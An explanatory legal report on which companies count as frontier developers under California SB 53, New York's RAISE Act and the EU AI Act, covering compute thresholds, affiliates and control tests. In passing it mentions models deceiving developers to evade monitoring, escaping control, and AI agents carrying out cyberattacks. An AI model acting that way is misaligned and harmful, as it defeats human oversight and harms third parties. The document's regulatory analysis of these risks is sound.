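# Who counts as the frontier developer under California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

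## The three laws and what they require

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The European Union has the AI Act, which is much broader but has a chapter on general-purpose models. Each law has to identify the company that owes the duties, which is hard because several companies are often involved in the same model.

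A company that trains a model may belong to a corporate group in which the parent earns most of the revenue, for example from advertising, and a sister company sells access to the model under its own brand. One of the sister's customers, a maker of hospital software, may then train the model further on medical text and sell the result. The laws use different starting points to decide which of these four companies must publish a safety framework, the document that explains how a company tests for catastrophic risks and contains them. California and New York start with the company that trained the model, and the parent's revenue helps determine how extensive that company's duties are. The EU starts with the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, which may well be the sister. The hospital-software maker will usually have none of the duties that apply to model developers.

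The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California handles AI risk.

### Compute, fine-tuning and corporate groups

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. New York uses the same definition. The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model", means much the same thing.

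All three laws sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a measure of speed. For a simple language model, training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP. Training one with a trillion parameters on the same text takes about 10^26 FLOP.

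Those two numbers are close to the bottom and top of the range of legal thresholds. The EU treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. The California and New York laws apply only to models starting at 10^26, ten times the EU's upper threshold.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, narrower dataset. Reinforcement learning, another common form of later training, rewards a model for outputs that score well. Both states add the computation a developer uses for later training to that of the original run. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

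Company law treats each company as a separate legal person that can own property, sign contracts, owe duties and face lawsuits in its own name. A subsidiary is therefore a different legal person from its sister companies and from its parent, even if the parent owns all its shares. A duty on the subsidiary doesn't bind its parent or sister companies unless a statute or a court extends it to them.

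Some AI companies include more than one legal entity. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a California lawsuit that three other advocacy groups joined, lists OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI Foundation as separate defendants, and likewise SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. It then calls the first pair "OpenAI" and the second "SpaceX". That shorthand is fine for describing an incident but less useful for deciding which legal entity has to publish a framework.

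### Where each law stands

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but objected in an attached memorandum that the bill put broad obligations on large models without enough specificity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and these became law on 27 March 2026 through Senate Bill 8828, which repealed and replaced the original article. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

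The rewrite of the RAISE Act changed who the law covers. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists the differences. The original covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The final version drops both tests and copies California's definitions nearly word for word. It also drops a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Comparisons of the two states' laws from before March 2026, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, therefore describe a version of the New York law that never took effect.

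New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the register. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

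In the EU, the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's powers over model providers took effect on schedule (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

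The main legal threat to the two state laws is federal preemption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. By early December 2026, Congress had passed nothing that displaces either of them. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override such laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a bipartisan House bill from June, which is still a draft, would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. SB 53 provides that it does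 not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

The states are moving toward more regulation. Illinois has enacted its own frontier law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 and, unlike the California and New York laws, requires third-party evaluation. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would bring independent audits back to New York, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In California, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to prepare recommendations on independent verification and emergency shutdown. As of mid-November, however, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) concluded that SB 53 was still the only binding law on frontier developers there. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier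 developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can adopt the changes.

### Duties in California and New York

Both state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

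A frontier developer is, roughly, a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, has these duties in both states:

- **Transparency report.** Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with a way for people to contact it. A model that stays inside the company needs no such report, because the duty arises only on deployment.
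- **Incident reports.** The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from the moment the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
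- **Honest statements.** The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

"Critical safety incident" is also a narrow term. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. So an AI agent that hacks a stranger's server, injures nobody and does a few million dollars of damage triggers a report only if it also deceived its developer in that way.

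A developer becomes a *large* frontier developer when it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Its main additional duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and to review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

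Both states let the company choose those thresholds and then hold it to them. This is a weaker requirement than a safety standard, since a developer could in principle write a modest framework and comply with it. It is still much stronger than a voluntary promise, because a large developer breaks the law if it breaks its own framework, and it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

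Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones, normally every three months. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaching the publication and reporting duties.

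California protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation by any frontier developer, and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The New York rewrite removed the equivalent section. New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Unlike California's law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the rewrite, also limits the act to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

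Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two tiers. A memo by the law firm Davis Polk at one point describes the 72-hour deadline as a duty of large developers, but the statute and the memo's own introduction apply it to all frontier developers. A small company with a very large model therefore has to meet the deadline too.

### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act also has two tiers, but it draws the line by the model, and revenue plays no part. The lower tier is Article 53, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

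- keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and hand it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its limits and can meet their own obligations;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

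Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers of genuinely free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

The EU AI Act addresses catastrophic risk mainly in Article 55, whose duties resemble California's and apply to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them by standardised methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

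A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The 10^23 figure comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A model above or below that figure may or may not count as general-purpose, depending on what it can do.

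Article 55 does not explicitly require providers to publish a safety framework. That commitment is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that its measures are adequate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
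| **Lower tier** | Model above 10^26 operations | Same | General-purpose model, indicated by more than 10^23 FLOP |
| **Duties** | Transparency report; incident reports in 15 days; no misleading risk statements; whistleblower protection | Transparency report; incident reports in 72 hours; no misleading risk statements | Documentation; information for downstream companies; copyright policy; training summary |
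| **Upper tier** | Same model, with revenue above $500 million including affiliates | Same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP or by designation |
| **Added duties** | Published framework; risk-assessment and internal-use summaries | Same, plus disclosure statement and fee | Evaluation; risk mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity |
| **Authorities** | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | DIGIT office; Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |

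Because the laws set different thresholds, the same company can have very different duties under each. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has no obligations under either state law, but if it sells that model in Europe, it is presumptively subject to all of Article 55. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer in both states but still doesn't have to publish a framework in either. If a company with billions in revenue then bought the start-up, it could have to publish one without doing any more training.

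## California and New York: the company that trains the model

California and New York define a frontier developer in the same words, apart from a cross-reference. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's definition is in section 22757.11(h) of the Business and Professions Code, in AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York's is in section 1420(8) of the General Business Law, from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026).

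A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer even if it never lets outsiders use the model, because neither part of the definition concerns selling, releasing or owning a model. Selling access to a model trained elsewhere, or holding its intellectual property, doesn't by itself make a company a frontier developer. Ownership matters in New York only because a large frontier developer has to renew its disclosure statement when the model changes owners. If two companies each meet both parts of the definition for the same model, both are its developers and both owe the duties.

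### Status from the start of training

Suppose a lab begins a training run in March and expects to finish in August at 3 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer from March, months before any release and with almost none of the compute used, because it has initiated the training and intends to use the rest. If it abandons the run in May at 4 × 10^25, it should no longer meet the definition, provided it has no other frontier model, because it has not reached the threshold and no longer intends to. A lab that planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 becomes a frontier developer once it decides to extend the run past 10^26. After a lab finishes a run above the threshold, "has trained" remains true of it indefinitely, and neither law has a rule under which the status expires.

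A company very probably becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, though the drafting is a little untidy. Both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and in March no such model exists yet. Under a literal reading, nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model until the training was over, and the words about intention would have no effect. Courts generally avoid readings that make words meaningless, and SB 53 also instructs them to construe it liberally.

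The developer's duties for the unfinished model are less clear. The duty to report incidents covers a developer's "frontier models", and a model that has had 5 × 10^25 operations of training may not be one yet. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving other foundation models. A lab halfway through its first very large run could therefore argue that it has nothing to report, even after a serious accident. California's whistleblower rules, however, cover risks from foundation models of any size, so an employee who manages critical safety risks is protected from the first day of the run.

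*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a frontier developer more loosely, as someone who has trained or "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough compute. Under the enacted text, a company with only a plan and enough compute isn't yet a frontier developer, because it hasn't initiated training. The analysis reproduces the statutory wording elsewhere, so the difference is probably just loose summary.

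A test based on intention lets a company work out early whether the law covers it, but outsiders can't easily check the answer. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether companies can determine their status before they begin training or deployment, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify that status.

### Who "initiates" training

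The meaning of "initiated" matters because several companies may be involved in starting a training run. The word could cover any company that causes training to begin, which could include ordering or paying for it, or only a company that starts doing the training itself. On the narrower reading, the word is included so that unfinished runs count.

The narrow sense fits the sentence better. "Has trained" pairs with "has used" for a finished run, and "initiated the training of" with "intends to use" for a run still under way. The committee's paraphrase has the same pattern. But the broad sense is a normal use of the word, and in California it gets some support from the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, which New York's act doesn't have.

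**A lab that rents a cloud company's chips** is clearly the frontier developer under the statute's text. The lab chooses the data and runs the training, and the definition depends on who used the computing power to train the model, regardless of who owns the hardware. The legislative history supports this reading. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed separate duties on operators of computing clusters, including evaluating whether customers intended to train a covered model. SB 53 has no equivalent. A cloud company would become a developer only if it took part in the training itself.

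**A customer that pays a contractor to train a model.** The contractor trained the model and used the compute, so it is a frontier developer even if it hands over the weights and keeps no rights. It is less clear whether the customer is one too. The customer initiated the training in the broad sense, but it must also have used, or intend to use, the compute. It probably meets that requirement if it rents the chips in its own name and the contractor only operates them. It probably doesn't if it pays a fixed price for a finished model and the contractor arranges everything. The EU's definition of a provider expressly includes a company that has a model developed for it, but the state laws have no such wording.

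When a parent company's board approves a subsidiary's training run, the subsidiary is clearly a frontier developer, but the parent probably isn't if all it did was vote. Approval might count as initiating the training in a broad sense, but a parent that has only approved a budget has not used any computing power to train a model. If a vote were enough, an outside investor with a veto over large spending would seem to be a developer too. The answer could change if the parent signs the cloud contract, employs the researchers and decides when the run starts, since it would then be doing much of the training itself. The text doesn't specify how much involvement would make the parent a developer.

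**Two companies that train a model together.** Suppose two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to a single training run. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person" used enough compute to meet the threshold, and each company contributed only 60% of the threshold amount. On a strict reading, neither company is the model's frontier developer.

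That result does not always follow. If the companies set up a joint subsidiary to do the training, the subsidiary is the developer. If they direct the whole run together, a court could find that each used all of the compute, regardless of who paid for which part. California's text leaves the point open, while New York's definition of "person" addresses it more directly.

### Who can be a "person"

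Section 1420(14) of New York's law lists individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, corporations and other bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "nongovernmental" leaves out public bodies, so a federal agency that trained a frontier model with its own staff would not be a frontier developer, but a private company that trained one for the agency would be.

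SB 53's main chapter doesn't define "person" in its codified definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The definitions of "person" in section 17 of the Government Code and section 18 of the Labor Code both list corporations, partnerships, limited liability companies, associations and organizations, but neither mentions a group acting in concert. Those sections govern their own codes, and SB 53's main chapter is in the Business and Professions Code. The chapter clearly covers companies, since it counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. It is less certain whether a public body, such as the University of California, could be a frontier developer.

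New York's phrase closes the gap for the two companies that train jointly. They are a group of persons acting in concert, and the group is a frontier developer because it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The same reasoning would apply to a parent company that split one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold.

It is less clear whether the phrase makes an ordinary corporate group a single developer. In such a group, one subsidiary might train the model while a sister company holds the cloud contracts and the parent directs both. These companies are separate legal persons, but they are plainly coordinating, and the definition counts a coordinating group as a person. Treating the group as one developer would also serve the law's purpose, because the group couldn't avoid or blur its duties by dividing the work among its companies.

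However, much of the act treats companies in a group as separate. It defines an affiliate as a *person* that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, which only makes sense if each company is its own person. It adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, which would hardly be necessary if the whole group were already the developer. The disclosure rules refer separately to a large frontier developer and its "ultimate parent". The drafting history doesn't support the broad reading either. The same definition of "person" was in the June 2025 bill, which had no affiliate rule and a different test for large developers, so it looks like standard drafting language that survived the rewrite.

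Common ownership alone probably does not make a group one developer, but companies that carry out a training run together may be one, whether or not they share an owner. Treating them as one would mainly affect who owes the duties. The developer's size tier would usually stay the same, because affiliates' revenue counts anyway. The act doesn't specify how a group with no legal personality would publish a framework or pay a penalty, or whether each member would be liable for all of it. No court has interpreted the phrase in this act, which is not yet in force. Section 1429 lets the state's new AI office make rules implementing the act, so the office could provide an answer before a court does.

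The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* was filed in November 2026 over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Like the advocacy groups' lawsuit, it uses one name for the company's two legal entities. Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition law and a nuisance provision, so the complaint is weak evidence of which entity the attorney general would treat as the frontier developer under SB 53.

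### New York's geographic limit and exemptions

Under section 1425, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated in the state, regardless of where the developer has its headquarters. It would apply to a Texas lab's model if the lab sold access to customers in Brooklyn, or if some of the lab's engineers trained the model from an office in Manhattan.

The limit matters most for unreleased models. A lab could sell one model in New York and keep a stronger one for its own researchers in Oregon. If nobody develops or operates the stronger model in New York, the state's incident-reporting and internal-use rules don't apply to it, even though the lab is a frontier developer and has duties for the model it sells. The act doesn't specify whether a model operates where its servers are, where its user is, or both.

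Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that SB 53 may apply outside California because it has no such limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that the RAISE Act's narrower scope may help it withstand legal challenges. The June 2025 bill already had the same limit, so it wasn't a late concession.

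The university exemption, in section 1426, covers only academic research on AI models, so a New York university that trained a frontier model as a commercial product would not be exempt for that work. A company that collaborates with a university isn't itself exempt. Unlike the June bill, the final wording limits the exemption to universities in New York. A Massachusetts university that made a frontier model available to New Yorkers would therefore have the same duties as a company.

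The rewrite also added an exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed consortium of New York research institutions with a shared computing center, and for its related institute. SB 53 exempts neither universities nor public research consortia. The lack of an exemption has little practical effect for now because academic institutions don't have the computing power to work at the scale of large developers, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

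The RAISE Act's fine for not having a current disclosure statement probably applies only to large frontier developers, though its wording is broader. The state's AI office can fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current statement, at $1,000 a day. The act never defines a large frontier model, so a company that merely runs someone else's model might worry that it could be fined. But the penalty depends on a missing statement that the section requires, and the section requires statements only from large frontier developers. The use of "large frontier model" is most likely a drafting error.

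### The spending test in the June 2025 bill

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025, covered a single tier of developer, the "large developer", which had to meet a spending test and have trained at least one frontier model. The definition did not include the word "initiated", so a company met it only after it had trained a model.

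An ordinary frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The $5 million figure in Cooley's comparison applied only to models made by knowledge distillation. Anyone with one ordinary frontier model had already met the separate requirement of $100 million in total spending, so that requirement mattered mainly for distillation. A company that spent $6 million distilling a model had made a frontier model, but it was not a large developer until its spending on all such models exceeded $100 million.

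The bill measured compute cost at average published US cloud prices when training began, so a company with its own chips couldn't lower the figure by using its cheaper internal costs. It counted only the final training run, not failed runs or earlier experiments. The person training the model assessed the cost, and the assessment had to be reasonable.

A cost test also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours, and costs about $83 million. The model would meet the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so the final law would cover it but the bill wouldn't have.

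The bill also treated anyone who bought all the rights to a frontier model as its developer, a rule the final law omits. Its requirements did not depend on a developer's revenue or affiliates, so a start-up that spent $150 million on one training run would have had to meet all of them, however little it earned.

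## Affiliates and the $500 million revenue test

In both states, a frontier developer's size tier depends on whether it, "together with its affiliates", had more than $500 million in gross revenues in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Both definitions are worded the same in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's text.

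The test has two steps. The first is to find a company that meets the definition of a frontier developer, which depends only on training. The second is to add that company's revenue to that of its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies. If the total is above $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer.

Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, but the extra duties fall on the "frontier developer", not on its affiliates. If a retailer owns an AI lab, the retailer may earn nearly all the revenue that puts the lab over the threshold and still have no duties under this test, because it has not trained a model. An affiliate has the extra duties only if it has trained a frontier model of its own.

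If a lab has $20 million in revenue and its parent has $100 billion, their combined revenue is $100.02 billion, so the lab is a large frontier developer. Neither law limits the count to AI revenue or to sales in the state, so the parent's revenue counts even if it all comes from groceries or from outside California and New York.

Some summaries of the revenue test omit affiliates. The discussion of scope by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions only the developer's own revenue, although the same document reproduces the full definition elsewhere. Davis Polk's memo *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) also mentions only the developer's own revenue. The lab in the example could read either passage and wrongly conclude that it did not meet the $500 million test.

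### What "control" means

Neither statute defines "control". A parent controls a wholly owned subsidiary under any definition, but the choice of definition matters a great deal for minority investors and joint ventures. A court or regulator could borrow one of several definitions from other laws.

| Law | What counts as control | Role of share ownership |
|---|---|---|
| California Corporations Code, section 160 | Power "to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a corporation | No fixed percentage, except a test of more than 50% of votes for a few sections on mergers and asset sales |
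| Federal securities rules (Rule 405 and Rule 12b-2) | The same power over any person, through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise" | No fixed percentage |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Control over the election of most directors, or power to exercise "a controlling influence" over management | More than 50% of any class of voting shares is also enough |
| New York Banking Law, section 143-b | Power to direct management and policies | Presumed at 10% of voting stock |
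| New York Insurance Law, section 1501 | Power to direct management and policies | Presumed at 10% of voting securities |

A California court would most likely read "control" as the power to direct management and policies. SB 53's definition of an affiliate closely follows the securities rules and section 150 of the Corporations Code, which uses the same three relationships and the same phrase about intermediaries. When a legislature borrows a legal term, courts usually presume that it also borrowed the settled meaning. The Corporations Code definitions aren't binding here, because they apply to that code and deal only with corporations. But section 160 shows that the legislature writes a majority-ownership rule when it wants one, and SB 53 doesn't contain one.

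The privacy statute matches SB 53 more closely on revenue than on control. It covers businesses with "annual gross revenues" above a set figure "in the preceding calendar year", almost exactly SB 53's phrase. But its definition of control belongs to a narrower rule about companies that share a brand and exchange personal data. Applying that definition to SB 53 would rarely change the result, since a company with a controlling influence over another's management can usually direct that management too.

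New York is harder to predict because the Department of Financial Services, which will run the RAISE Act's register, already applies the 10% presumptions to banks and insurers. Under the banking and insurance laws, a person with 10% of the votes has to show that it doesn't have control. The presumptions are meant to let the state vet anyone who might gain influence over a bank or an insurer. They are less suited to a size test because a 10% shareholder's revenue is a poor measure of how much a lab can spend on compliance.

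The department has a better model in its own cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, which also uses affiliates' revenue to sort companies by size. Part 500 defines control as the power to direct management and policies, with no 10% presumption. New York also rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's definitions, and a much wider definition of control would undo some of that alignment. The department would probably borrow the Part 500 definition, or leave "control" undefined and reach the same result case by case. It could still adopt a presumption by rulemaking, but only after public notice and comment, as Davis Polk points out.

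### Minority investors, joint ventures and founders

Suppose an independent lab has $300 million in revenue. Its biggest investor, a company with $50 billion in revenue, holds 30% of the votes and one of seven board seats. If control means the power to direct management, the investor probably doesn't have it, because the other shareholders and the other six directors can outvote it. The lab would then count only its own $300 million and would not be large. If the law instead presumed control at 10% of the votes, the total would be $50.3 billion and the lab would be large unless it could rebut the presumption. If New York adopted that presumption and California didn't, the lab could be large in New York but not in California.

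Control under a management test depends on more than the percentage of shares owned. An investor with 30% may have effective control if the other 70% is spread among hundreds of shareholders who rarely vote. It may also have control by contract, for example if it can choose the chief executive. Investors commonly have vetoes over a sale of the company or the issue of new shares, which mostly protect the value of their investment, but a veto over every annual budget and senior hire would be much closer to control.

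A 50/50 joint venture is the hardest case. Say company A has $400 million in revenue, company B has $350 million, and the lab they own together has $10 million. Either owner can block a decision, but neither can make one alone. There are three plausible results:

- If neither owner controls the lab, only the lab's $10 million counts, and it is not large.
- If A has a casting vote, A controls the lab and the total is $410 million, which is still not enough.
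- If A and B control the lab jointly, all three revenues count. The total is $760 million and the lab is large.

The third result is plausible if the owners have agreed to run the lab together, since between them they direct everything it does. It also fits the purpose of the revenue test, because both owners back the lab financially. But the statutes don't mention joint control, and a court looking for a single controller would not find one. California's privacy statute avoids this problem with a separate rule for joint ventures in which each business has at least a 40% interest, but SB 53 has no such rule.

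Two companies can also be under common control because one person controls both. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes in both an AI lab with $100 million in revenue and a payments company with $450 million. The companies have no dealings with each other, but they are under common control, so their combined revenue is $550 million and the lab counts as large. The payments company still has no obligations as a frontier developer. Liang Wenfeng, for example, founded and controls both DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, and High-Flyer, a hedge fund. If DeepSeek trained a frontier model, High-Flyer's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total.

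The founder's position as chief executive of both companies would be weaker evidence of control than the votes. New York's insurance law expressly provides that being an officer or director does not by itself give a person control. Under a general management test, a chief executive whom the board can dismiss has authority over the company but doesn't ultimately control it.

### Which revenue counts, and when

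The test uses revenue from the last full calendar year. Suppose a lab earned $300 million in 2026, and its sales for 2027 pass $500 million in March. It isn't large at any time in 2027, because the test still uses its 2026 revenue. It becomes large on 1 January 2028 and stays large throughout that year, even if its sales collapse in February. AI companies often announce annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but the test doesn't use it.

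The delay gives a growing lab several months' notice, but no grace period follows it. The law firm alert *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) advises companies approaching the thresholds to prepare well in advance, since the obligations start once they cross. The lab in this example would need a framework ready on January 1. A company whose financial year ends in June would also have to recalculate its revenue for the calendar year.

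Neither law defines "gross revenues", so it is somewhat unclear how to count sales between affiliates. Suppose a lab earns $300 million, including $200 million from a sister company that pays for access to its models, and the sister company earns $250 million from outside customers. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million, which makes the lab a large developer. But the group has received only $350 million from outsiders, and its consolidated accounts would show that figure because they treat the group as one company and cancel out internal sales.

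The word "collectively" gives some support to the consolidated figure. So does the test's purpose of measuring resources, since moving money between two subsidiaries doesn't make the group richer. However, "gross" normally means before deductions, and California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favors wider coverage. The consolidated reading seems slightly better, but a lab that relied on it would be taking a risk.

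A lab's revenue can also be unclear when it sells through a partner. If customers pay a cloud company $600 million for a lab's models and the cloud company keeps $150 million, the lab may record either $600 million or $450 million, depending on which company accounting rules treat as the seller. Only the first figure is above the $500 million threshold for a large developer. The statutes don't refer to any accounting standard, but a court would probably start with the lab's audited accounts.

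**A purchase in the middle of the year** can leave it unclear when a lab becomes large. Suppose a company with $2 billion in 2026 revenue buys a lab with $20 million in revenue on 1 July 2027. The lab might become large that day, because its new affiliate had $2 billion in revenue the year before. Or it might become large only in 2028, if the two companies had to be affiliates during the year in which they earned the revenue.

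The immediate reading fits the text better. The definition adds the revenues of the developer's affiliates, which most naturally means its current affiliates, and the past tense applies only to what they earned. Under this reading, the lab would need to have a framework in place when the sale closes. Likewise, if a large parent sells a lab in July, the lab could drop out of the upper tier the same day, whereas under the other reading it would stay there at least until the end of the year. California's privacy statute fixes 1 January as the date for measuring revenue, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't fix a date.

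### OpenAI, Anthropic and labs with little revenue

A shareholder's percentage can be a poor guide to control, as OpenAI's structure shows. When it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would hold about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft about 27%. New investment has since changed those percentages. But the Foundation also received the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, so it controls the company under any test based on the power to direct management, even though its initial stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

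Microsoft probably does not control OpenAI. In its securities filings, Microsoft accounts for its stake under the equity method, which companies use when they have significant influence over another company but not control. Accounting rules don't determine what a state statute means, but they address a similar question. If New York presumed control at 10% of the votes, Microsoft could cite the Foundation's power over the board to rebut the presumption.

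The case that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic is even weaker. According to court filings reported by the New York Times in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seats or board observers. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, and its annual reports describe notes that convert into non-voting preferred stock. On those terms, neither investment would trigger even a 10% presumption of control, because the presumption counts only voting shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of the board.

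Both investors also sell Anthropic computing power, and a supplier may have influence over a lab that depends on it. Such influence is unlikely to count as control by contract. New York's insurance law excludes commercial contracts for goods or non-management services from its definition of control, and an ordinary cloud contract would fall within that exclusion.

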